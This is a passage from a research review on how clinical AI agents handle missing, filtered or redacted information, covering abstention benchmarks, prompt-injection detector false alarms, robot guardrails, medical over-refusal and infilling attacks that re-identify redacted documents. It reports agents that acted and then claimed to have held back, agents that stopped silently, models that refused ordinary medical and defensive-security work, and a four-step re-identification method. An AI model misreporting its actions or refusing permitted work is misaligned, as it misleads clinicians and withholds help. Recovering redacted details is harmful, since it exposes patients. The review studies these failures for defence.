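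HiL-Bench also makes asking easy, since its instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and when to consult them. Models asked far less often in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks that involved finding information, where users often left requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something already stated.

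Agents may also ask about the wrong detail. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared tasks with missing information to tasks with ambiguous information, and estimated how much the answers to the agents' questions would have helped. When the goal was missing or unclear, the answers would have raised success by about 15 percentage points. When a constraint was missing, success was about 34 points lower than when the constraint was ambiguous, and answers would have closed only 0.1 point of that difference. One likely reason is that an agent can tell when it has no goal, but can't easily tell when it hasn't been told about a rule. Keller's detox is more like a hidden constraint, since nothing in the request for a medication plan implies it.

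### How often agents stop, guess or state an assumption

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to complete. The other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing value, conflicting evidence or a broken tool. On the tasks they shouldn't have completed, the agents behaved as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
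|---|---|
| Refused or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Stopped without explaining the problem | 17.8% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

These figures cover all eight types of problem in the benchmark. When the problem was a missing value in a task the model could otherwise complete, the model correctly held back between 36.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 76.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. Models were no more cautious when a mistake would change something, for example by sending an email, than when the task was only to report information.

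The 2.6% is small, but it could be the most dangerous result in a hospital. A doctor who reads that the agent held back a prescription has no reason to cancel it. A silent stop does less harm if someone notices that the plan is unfinished.

Agents don't always stop when they notice that information is missing. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) tested agents on a long series of sums in which they lost access to earlier results. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it no longer had a number it needed, then continued. A GPT-5.6 model gave a wrong total without mentioning the missing number.

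Instructions can sharply reduce guessing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models reference material that covered only some parts of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, but adding a sentence to the prompt telling it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. The same sentence reduced the rate for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%, though Llama then withheld answers to 7% of the parts the material did cover.

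The type of filtering may also affect whether a model guesses. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) asked small open models which disease a drug treats or should not be used with, after editing the reference text. One edit deleted every sentence that named the disease, and the other replaced the disease with its broader family, as a generalization filter might. The models chose "not enough information" 17.4 percentage points less often with the broader name than with the deletion. In the main experiment, about half of the extra answers that models gave with such vague text were wrong, and telling the models to abstain didn't solve the problem.

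Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this disadvantage of generalization. "Addiction treatment" gives Keller's agent more information than a blank does, but it may also lead the agent to assume that the drug was alcohol. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, though, which listed the wrong diseases as options. Without the options, no model produced the exact disease from the broader name. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, which may behave differently.

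An agent that lacks a detail can also make an assumption and state it. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on everyday tasks such as planning a trip. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state the assumptions they made about missing information, while Qwen and Google's models more often left them unstated. A stated assumption is still a guess, but a doctor can check it. "Assuming no previous opioid use" at the top of Keller's medication plan could prompt the doctor to look at the original chart.

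### Clinical decisions with missing facts

In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would ask for a missing fact before deciding if a hospital had to report a safety incident to the state of Minnesota. In 1,362 synthetic reports, they withheld a fact that could change the decision, but the model could ask a simulated records system for it. The table shows how often each model made its decision without asking anything.

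| Model | Decided without asking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 70B (medical) | 98.8% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 99.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (medical) | 99.9% |

The medical models did worst by a wide margin. Han and colleagues suspect that clinical training rewards confident answers in a single turn. Llama 3.1 8B scores well in the table, but many of its questions did not ask about the withheld fact, and it reached the right decision in only 43.8% of these cases, compared with 92.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital therefore needs to check whether an agent's questions are about the missing information, in addition to checking that it asks questions.

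Models also sometimes answer questions about facts that a patient's record doesn't contain. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tested this with 1,500 questions for which the only correct response was that the information was insufficient. The rate at which four models answered anyway ranged from 9% to 30% with the full record, and from 1% to 12% with only the notes from the latest visit. About 54% of the genuine errors with the full record were invented values. A long chart may lead a model to respond as if it has enough information even when the relevant fact is missing. This is a concern for filters that remove a few words and leave the rest of the chart intact.

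The best results come from a test in which the agent knew which facts it needed. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six standard risk scores, such as one for chest pain. Each score combines a short list of findings, some of which were missing from the case notes. A Claude Opus 5.5 agent received the note and the list of findings, and could question a simulated clinician. It answered before it had enough information in 0.2% of cases. The rate rose to 2.7% when the clinician sometimes didn't know or gave a wrong answer.

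Vera Zúñiga also tested a system that never answered too early. A language model labels each finding as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary software calculates the range of scores still possible. Suppose a patient has 2 points on the chest pain score and an unknown blood test could add up to 2 more, so the final score could be anywhere from 2 to 4. A score of 3 or less is low risk and 4 is moderate, so the system requests the test result. If the patient had 0 points, the test couldn't change the category and the system wouldn't request it. With a reliable clinician, this method was as accurate as asking about every unknown finding and needed about half as many questions.

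Treating every missing finding as normal put 8.5% of patients in a risk category that was too low. When the clinician was unreliable, this approach had the highest overall accuracy of the five methods tested, 88.0%, compared with 83.5% for the Opus agent. It rarely asked questions, so it rarely had to give up for lack of a reply, which the scoring counted as an error. But it still put 8.4% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.5% for the agent.

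## Tests and user reports of filters that block whole inputs

The web agents in the GapLeak experiments were missing only one detail, but a filter set to block can withhold an entire document, tool result or request from an agent because of one phrase. If it blocks Ruth Keller's chart because of the phrase "heroin detox", the agent also loses the hip fracture, the allergies and the current drugs, which redaction would have left in place.

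A missing chart is easier to notice than a missing phrase, but the agent may receive only an error that doesn't show which phrase caused it or whether trying again would help. If the software around the agent drops one flagged note out of forty and continues, the agent gets no sign that anything is missing, just as when a filter deletes a phrase without marking the gap.

### How small error rates add up

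An agent may read dozens of tool outputs during one task, and a false alarm on any of them can stop it. If a filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with n outputs is:

- 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False alarms per output | 5 outputs | 20 outputs | 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
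| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

A filter that is right about 99% of harmless outputs would therefore interrupt almost two-thirds of tasks with 100 outputs.

Real detectors are often much worse than that. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that look for prompt injection in what an agent's tools return. The main test used AgentDojo, a security benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, along with the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran those calls without an attack or a language model. This produced 339 outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs, and did the same with 675 customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench.

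The table's last column shows how many AgentDojo attacks each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless outputs.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% |
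| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% |

The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, so the formula predicts that ProtectAI v2 would stop 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% in the table. It predicts 70% for PIGuard, but PIGuard stopped 59.8%, probably because its false alarms tended to fall in the same tasks.

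Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks and flagged almost nothing harmless, so these false alarms weren't necessary for better security. ProtectAI v2, by contrast, caught almost no attacks once its threshold was high enough to make false alarms rare.

### Why ordinary text does not predict these errors

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but it stopped 69% of AgentDojo tasks. A team that had tested it on web pages would have expected it to stop about 2% of those tasks.

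The difference seems to come from the text's format. Web pages and emails are mostly prose, whereas tools return labelled fields, lists and short confirmations. In one AgentDojo task, the agent changes a password and the tool returns a "message" field containing "Password updated." PIGuard gave this output the highest possible attack score.

Liu also changed the format while keeping the content. Removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about the same share of attacks. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the text's source. When Liu labelled τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

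Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data. This fits the results for attacks. PIGuard trained on more than a thousand examples from the BIPIA benchmark, and it caught 95.1% of the attacks there but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. The explanation fits false alarms less well. Prompt Guard 2 hardly ever raised one, though its documentation doesn't mention training on agent data. Sheltron did train on such data, yet it flagged 10.6% of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

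Detectors with many false alarms on AgentDojo usually had many on τ-bench too, but Prismor's false alarm rate rose from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench. A hospital would do best to test a detector on its own agent's tool outputs before relying on it. This test is easy to run because it requires only ordinary records, without any attacks.

### When a filter mistakes a recipe for an attack

Some filters try to remove only the planted instructions and keep the rest of the tool output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small language model to do this. It reads the user's request and each tool output, then copies the output without any commands that don't belong there.

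In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to add the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies to a grocery list. The agent opens a file that contains several recipes and no attack. DataFilter removes part of the instructions for a different recipe, spaghetti carbonara. Wang and colleagues suspect that it reacted to lines such as "Quickly pour in the eggs", which have the same grammar as an attacker's command. Only the context shows that these lines are addressed to a cook and not to the agent.

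This error probably did no harm, since the user wanted only the cookie ingredients. Someone who asked for the carbonara method could have lost the step of taking the pan off the heat, which stops the eggs from scrambling. Medical notes contain many similar instructions. If Keller's chart contained the line "Call the addiction clinic before giving any opioid", a filter that screens for commands might delete the most important sentence in the chart.

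An early version of DataFilter, which didn't see the user's request, blocked every AgentDojo attack by discarding anything that looked like an instruction, including many harmless ones. The finished version was much more selective. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 79.4% of AgentDojo tasks with DataFilter and 81.4% without it, a difference of about two tasks.

In the same experiment, GPT-4o completed 71.1% of the tasks with Prompt Guard 2 in place, about ten tasks fewer than with no defence. Liu's replay suggests that the detector would stop only two. GPT-4o's results vary from run to run, which may explain some of the difference. A live agent may also open records that aren't in AgentDojo's model solutions.

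### What a result of no false positives can establish

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a similar defence, a sanitizer that prompts a general-purpose language model to rewrite each tool output. They report that it missed 0.47% of attacks on AgentDojo and had no false positives.

However, the paper's appendix contains two harmless outputs that the sanitizer flagged as unsafe. One was a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. It included an amount, a bank account number and a request for payment, as a fraudulent bill would. The other was the user's own account number. Because it differed from the landlord's number in the user's request, the sanitizer treated it as a possible attempt to redirect the money and returned an empty result. The paper doesn't reconcile these examples with its count of zero.

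With no attack present, the sanitizer lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 83.0% to 74.1%, although each figure has a margin of error of more than five points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that got worse in at least two of three runs. They attributed the decline to the sanitizer's deletions in two tasks and to the agent's mistakes in the other seven.

Their experiments also support Liu's finding that detectors can keep agents from completing most tasks. GPT-4o completed 83.0% of AgentDojo tasks and 51.7% of τ-bench tasks without a detector. When it used AgentDojo's built-in detector, which is apparently ProtectAI's, the rates fell to 41.5% and 6.9%.

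AgentDojo gives stronger evidence that a filter is bad than that it is good. A filter that blocks "Password updated." will probably block other routine messages too. A test with no false alarms shows only that the filter handled 97 simulated tasks, none of them medical. Even for those tasks the result is imprecise, because zero false alarms in 339 outputs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, false alarms would interrupt nearly 60% of tasks with 100 outputs.

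The benchmark's results under attack have further problems. Some attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails regardless of the filter. Under some scoring rules, an agent that completes the task but sends an extra message also counts as failing. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed such errors, GPT-4o's completion rate under attack without any defence rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

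### Safety filters on household robots

False alarms can be just as serious a problem for agents that control machines. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six safety filters, or guardrails, on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o. Some guardrails check the user's instruction before the robot plans anything, while others check the plan or each action. The researchers gave the robot 300 safe tasks, as well as dangerous instructions disguised in five ways. The table shows four of the guardrails, with Llama Guard and EMBGuard set to check the text of the plan.

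| Guardrail | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Disguised dangerous instructions that led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 21.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard | 31.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that guardrails make robots complete fewer tasks mainly because they wrongly block safe ones. A calculation supports this. If EMBGuard blocked a random 31.1% of tasks and had no other effect, the robot would complete 44.6% of all the tasks, which is close to the 45.8% it did complete. For Llama Guard, the same calculation gives 50.7%, and the actual figure was 53.0%. With RoboSafe, the robot completed more than the predicted 5.8%, perhaps because RoboSafe can send a rejected plan back for revision instead of ending the task.

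Unlike the prompt-injection detectors, the guardrails in this table that prevented more harm also blocked more safe tasks. RoboSafe prevented the most harm but made the robot nearly useless.

### User reports of blocked psychiatric notes

Complaints about blocked clinical notes come mainly from software developers on Microsoft's help forum. These user reports don't include how many notes the filter blocked, and nobody on the forum tested the claims independently.

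In *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) described a transcription tool for psychologists and psychiatrists that used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service. According to the post, the service's content filter reliably blocked routine phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied" and "no self-injury intentions", even after the developers had relaxed it as far as they could. Both phrases can record that a clinician asked about a danger and found none. An agent that never receives the note can't tell whether the clinician asked.

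Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, reported a similar problem with an agent that writes up doctors' appointments. If a patient mentioned self-harm or violence, the agent's run could end with the status "incomplete", even with the self-harm filter at its lowest blocking level. If the report is accurate, these patients are the most likely to end up without a note, although their notes matter most.

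A Microsoft moderator who replied to Müller agreed that the filter can wrongly treat such statements as unsafe, because it can't inherently distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent.

In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, researchers sent 200 emergency department notes to GPT-4 through the same cloud service. The content filter prevented a usable response for three of them, and the researchers excluded those notes. At that rate, a patient with 20 notes would have a 26% chance of losing at least one to the filter.

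### Studies of refusals in medicine and security

Most models rarely refuse general medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended questions in nine languages, and the highest overall refusal rate was 0.44%, for GPT-4o. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal to ten of them (1.6%) and Claude Fable 5 to three (0.5%), while no other model refused any. Opus 5's refusals were concentrated on questions about psychiatric drugs and requests from clinicians about patient care, so the average understates how often a hospital would get refusals.

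*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect, from tests on eight benchmarks in July. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of medical exam questions in MedQA, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts, and 99.4% of cases in RareBench, which lists a patient's symptoms and asks for likely rare diseases. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none of the RareBench cases and at most 0.4% of the other text questions.

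The refused questions weren't unusually hard. Fable 5 scored 79.7% on MedQA when refusals counted as errors and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Most of the MedQA questions it refused were about basic science, such as how a disease or drug works. On RareBench, it refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic diseases in children and a smaller share of autoimmune diseases in adults. Refusals on the paper's other benchmarks account for all 1,945 it reports, so there were none on its two radiology benchmarks. A hospital could therefore test such a model on X-ray questions, find no refusals, and later get no answer about a child with a metabolic disease.

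*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a national competition. The models refused or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 43.8% for strengthening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused more often when a request stated that the work was authorized (21.8%) than when it didn't (11.6%).

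All three models in that study date from 2024, and the researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that phrase searches can overcount or undercount refusals. On its test prompts, a phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with a judged rate of 20.9%, and gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with a judged rate of 11.5%.

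Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently after a refused request and report the job as done, whereas a person can rephrase the request. They didn't test this, though some agents in the AgentAbstain experiments did stop without explanation.

Refusal rates can also combine decisions by two systems. On a set of difficult prompts for measuring excessive refusals, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that Anthropic's separate filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would therefore have left about three-quarters of these refusals in place.

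### What providers offer as remedies

Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it deliberately blocked many legitimate requests because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that doing so let it release Fable 5 for other uses. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that an update had cut biology blocks by about 85%. Okonkwo and colleagues' results predate that change, so they probably overstate the current problem. The filters still cover much of virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

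Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new security filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Another remedy is to pass a blocked request to a less capable model, so that the agent gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as working this way, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of it in their tests. All 1,945 refusals were labelled as coming from Fable 5, and every refusal on RareBench was empty. Developers who rely on a backup model should check that it responds.

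Microsoft's moderator told Müller that the company allows narrow exceptions for clinical notes in tightly controlled medical systems. Applicants need safeguards such as verified clinician logins, patient consent and full audit logs. Müller had already requested an exception and seen no change.

In the meantime, the moderator suggested that a clinician review each transcript and send the model only redacted or approved sections. Human review could catch errors that an automatic filter would miss, but removing the passage about suicidal thoughts could leave a gap that goes unnoticed, whereas a block is obvious.

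## Experiments in inferring redacted details from the surrounding text

When a filter redacts a chart instead of blocking it entirely, most of the text remains, and a model can sometimes use it to infer what the filter removed. For example, a model might infer an addiction from a medication list.

An agent might correctly infer Ruth Keller's heroin addiction from the counselling appointments left in her chart. It might instead plausibly but wrongly conclude that she had a drinking problem. Or it might use the appointments as a proxy, acting on a clue associated with the hidden fact without stating the fact itself. For example, it could recommend weaker pain relief for anyone who attends counselling.

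A model that correctly infers a redacted detail recovers what the filter was meant to hide, and a plausible error puts an unmarked guess into a medical decision. If the medication plan wrongly mentions "a history of alcohol dependence", the doctor will probably assume this came from the chart, and nobody will think about lost opioid tolerance. Both failures can happen in one document, because a model that fills in ten blanks may get three right and seven wrong. Proxy use is the hardest to notice, since nothing in the plan names the hidden fact.

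### How an infilling attack works

Infilling means having a language model write the missing words in a gap. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, combined it with a search for background documents. Their method has four steps:

1. A search program compares the redacted document with a database and retrieves the 100 most similar documents.
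2. The system cuts these into overlapping passages of about 600 characters. For each mask, a second search model uses the words around the mask to select the passages most likely to contain the answer.
3. A language model reads the selected passages and the text around the mask, then writes a value for the mask.
4. The system inserts that value into the document and moves on to another mask, in random order, until none are left.

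The model uses each guess as evidence for later ones. If it fills in the right city, it may find the right hospital more easily, but a wrong city can lead to errors in every later guess.

The researchers attacked 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 synthetic clinical notes about 85 invented patients. They varied what the attacker could search:

- Level 1: nothing
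- Level 2: related documents, but none of the originals
- Level 3: the Level 2 documents and the originals of other redacted documents
- Level 4: all of these and the original of the document under attack

The researchers used GLM, a small model they trained for this task on Wikipedia biographies, and Mistral, a larger general-purpose model to which they gave no extra training. The table shows the share of masks for which each model restored the exact original words.

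| Documents | Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GLM | 6.3% | 7.6% | 9.6% | 80.1% |
| Court judgments | GLM | 0.8% | 11.3% | 14.3% | 66.0% |
| Court judgments | Mistral | 0.9% | 10.6% | 11.0% | 37.3% |
| Clinical notes | GLM | 18.3% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 90.9% |
| Clinical notes | Mistral | 4.8% | 4.5% | 19.9% | 30.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack can recover up to 80% of the masked items. This appears to be the Level 4 result for biographies, where the search can find the unredacted biography. In that case the model is mostly copying, and an agent with the same search results would have access to the document the filter was supposed to hide.

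Level 2 is also generous for the court judgments. A language model used each judgment to write a news article, a blog post and a court report for the database, so the setting resembles a case with plenty of press coverage.

For clinical notes, Level 3 is probably the closest to a hospital agent's situation. The invented patients had about three or four notes each, so a detail missing from one note could appear in another. GLM restored 63% of places, 30% of dates and 15% of people's names at this level. A hospital agent could find missing details in the same way if the hospital filtered Keller's discharge summary but let the agent search unfiltered nursing notes. However, the synthetic notes were short and very similar, and real ones may be harder to fill in.

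GLM's 18.3% at Level 1 is less alarming than it looks because the filter masked every number, including words such as "first" and "second". GLM restored 48% of plain numbers and 30% of those words, but only 10% of dates and almost no names or places. The court judgments better show how well models infer personal attributes, such as diagnoses, jobs and ages. GLM restored 9% of these without background documents and 20% at Level 2.

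### Plausible errors in the filled-in text

The infilling prompt required Mistral to return only a value, with no option to mark a detail as unknown. A low recovery rate therefore means the finished document contains many wrong details rather than many blanks.

In one example from Charpentier and Lison, the filter masked the names of a Polish applicant and the government's representative, along with several dates. With no background documents, GLM gave both people the same invented name. At Level 3 it named the representative correctly, probably because the same official appears in other Polish cases. But it gave the applicant someone else's name, and a case number and filing date to match, apparently from another judgment. It repeated all three errors at Level 4, even though the database now contained the right answers.

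These errors are hard to spot because they are consistent with one another. Mistral's Level 1 errors were much easier to notice. The model filled in the applicant's name as "Polish" and the filing date as "Poland".

Wrong guesses can improve privacy. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) studied text in which a privacy tool had replaced words with randomly chosen alternatives. The tool changed each word separately, so the context still held clues to the original. When language models reconstructed the text, they recovered some of its meaning and sometimes made the author easier to identify. The reconstructed text always read more smoothly than the randomized text, and in other settings it also protected the author better. Fluent text with the wrong details might suit an organisation publishing reviews, but a hospital would not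 want to base a prescription on it.

### What reasoning and the order of filling add

Later in 2025, Charpentier and Lison's *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* reused the 127 court judgments with two versions of a small model, Qwen3 4B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

They also varied the order in which the model fills the masks. One option is to start with the masks about which the model is most certain, meaning those with the lowest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each token of its answer. Another is to fill the document several times in different orders, add up the probabilities for each candidate, and choose the one with the highest total. If one run produces "heroin" with a probability of 0.6 and two runs produce "alcohol" with 0.4 each, "alcohol" is chosen because its total is 0.8.

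The table shows the share of exact matches. "General" means background documents like those at Level 2, and "worst case" means the database also contains the original judgments.

| Order of filling | General, direct | General, reasoning | Worst case, direct | Worst case, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top to bottom | 10.5% | 12.9% | 44.7% | 51.3% |
| Bottom to top | 11.4% | 13.2% | 36.8% | 53.9% |
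| Random | 11.5% | 14.1% | 37.1% | 53.7% |
| Most certain first | 12.1% | 14.5% | 42.8% | 55.0% |
| Vote across all orders | 14.5% | 15.3% | 48.7% | 57.2% |

For a single order, reasoning added about two points with general knowledge and 7–17 points in the worst case. Reasoning seems to help a model find an answer in the documents more than it helps infer one they don't contain. It took about 25 times as long. With general knowledge, voting raised the direct model's score to that of the reasoning model's best single run.

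Charpentier and Lison call the effect of order negligible. That fits most of the table, but in the worst case the direct model did eight points better from the top than from the bottom. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

Even the best result with general knowledge failed to recover the exact original words for about 85% of masks. Some of the wrong answers were close, such as "John Smith" for "Mr John Smith", but a more lenient score that gives credit for individual words reached only 26.9%. The leading models of 2026 are far larger than Qwen3 4B and would probably do better, partly because their training data may include these public judgments.

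### Race in nursing notes and medical images

Earlier studies tried to infer a general attribute rather than restore the exact words. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes on almost 58,000 patients in Boston and New York. They deleted terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", then trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White.

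The best models had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so guessing would score 0.5. Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others may have reflected differences in care. Nurses mentioned bruising and redness more often for White patients, perhaps because they missed these signs on darker skin. A few remaining words, such as "Baptist" and "kosher", strongly hinted at background, but the Boston model still scored 0.73 after the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race.

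Forty-two physicians who read ten of the redacted notes identified the patient's race only 54% of the time. Adam and colleagues conclude that models can detect race where human experts can't. The comparison gives less support for this than it seems to, because they chose four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would have scored about 50% on them.

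They also simulated the effect on treatment by inventing a treatment that eligible Black patients received less often than White patients, then training a model on those decisions using the redacted notes. A gap of 10 percentage points in the training data produced a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10. The model reproduced part of the bias without being given anyone's race, which is proxy use, but the researchers had planted the bias themselves.

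Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that models can also infer race from medical images (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). Their preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), reports that models could do this even when the images were cropped or degraded, and that clinical experts could not. In a later study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well. The models seemed to predict race through other characteristics that differed between the groups of patients, and removing race from a record won't remove those characteristics.

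### Newer tests with language models

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used notes on 170,283 New York patients. After a standard tool had removed the identifiers, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and local income level, and the year and month of the note. BERT beat chance on all six with as few as 1,000 training examples. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but sex isn't on the Safe Harbor list, so the notes presumably still contained words such as "she" and "pregnant".

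The borough results are more informative. The model's AUC was 0.59 with only the diagnosis, 0.78 with the filtered note and 0.83 with the original note. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the risk comes from content the filter leaves in place, which is probably an overstatement. A model that could read every patient's address should identify the borough almost every time, so an AUC of 0.83 suggests that the original notes seldom included addresses or that the model used them poorly. The filter may also have missed some place names, which would raise the score for filtered notes.

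In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 620 résumés that differed only in a short passage about the applicant's activities and interests. Every résumé listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, correctly identified the applicant's ethnocultural background 76% of the time on average. The rate was 100% when the clues were explicit and ranged from 9% to 69% when they were faint. Even then, the models tended to name a group, although they could have answered that they couldn't tell. A model that can infer an applicant's background won't necessarily use it.

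When the same models rated the résumés for a job, the scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100 on average. The shortlisting test was less informative because most of the models recommended every applicant.

Some attributes are also easier to infer than others. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Gender remained easy to recover after anonymization and gender-neutral rewording, mostly because of a small set of word choices, but ethnicity was hard to recover.

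Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether a name acts as a proxy for race and sex in a decision like Keller's. They gave 17 models the same pain cases with eight patient identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the identity, and others only suggested it through a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. The evidence against bias is strongest for pain ratings. For opioid decisions, the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

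The choice of model mattered far more. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

### Guesses with nothing to recover

Some models guess even when the text contains no clue. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 medical cases that did not indicate the patient's sex and asked four models to choose male or female. All four labelled every psychiatry patient female and every urology patient male. A reader could mistake these stereotyped answers for inferences from the case.

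When the models could abstain, GPT-4o mini always did. At a middle setting for randomness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained 84% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% and DeepSeek 58%. These are older models, and newer ones may abstain more often. A hospital form with a required field and no "unknown" option would force an agent to choose, as the forced-choice version of the test did.

A model can also draw conclusions from the fact that information is missing. In a sample response from *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025), a model assessing a heart patient's risk of death suggests that three missing measurements "may reflect clinical stability". Doctors do order fewer tests for patients who seem well, but if a filter had removed the results, the model would be treating a redaction as evidence that the patient was stable.

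The table shows what the main studies measured. The third column covers only studies that examined the guesses themselves, because a study can count wrong answers without checking whether they look believable.

| Study | Correct recovery | Plausible errors | Use in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charpentier and Lison, infilling | Yes | Examples only | No |
| Adam and colleagues | Yes | No | Simulated, with planted bias |
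| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and Xiao | Yes | Partly, through guesses on faint clues | Yes; no effect detected |
| Tsintsiper and colleagues | Nothing to recover | Yes | Not for the guesses |
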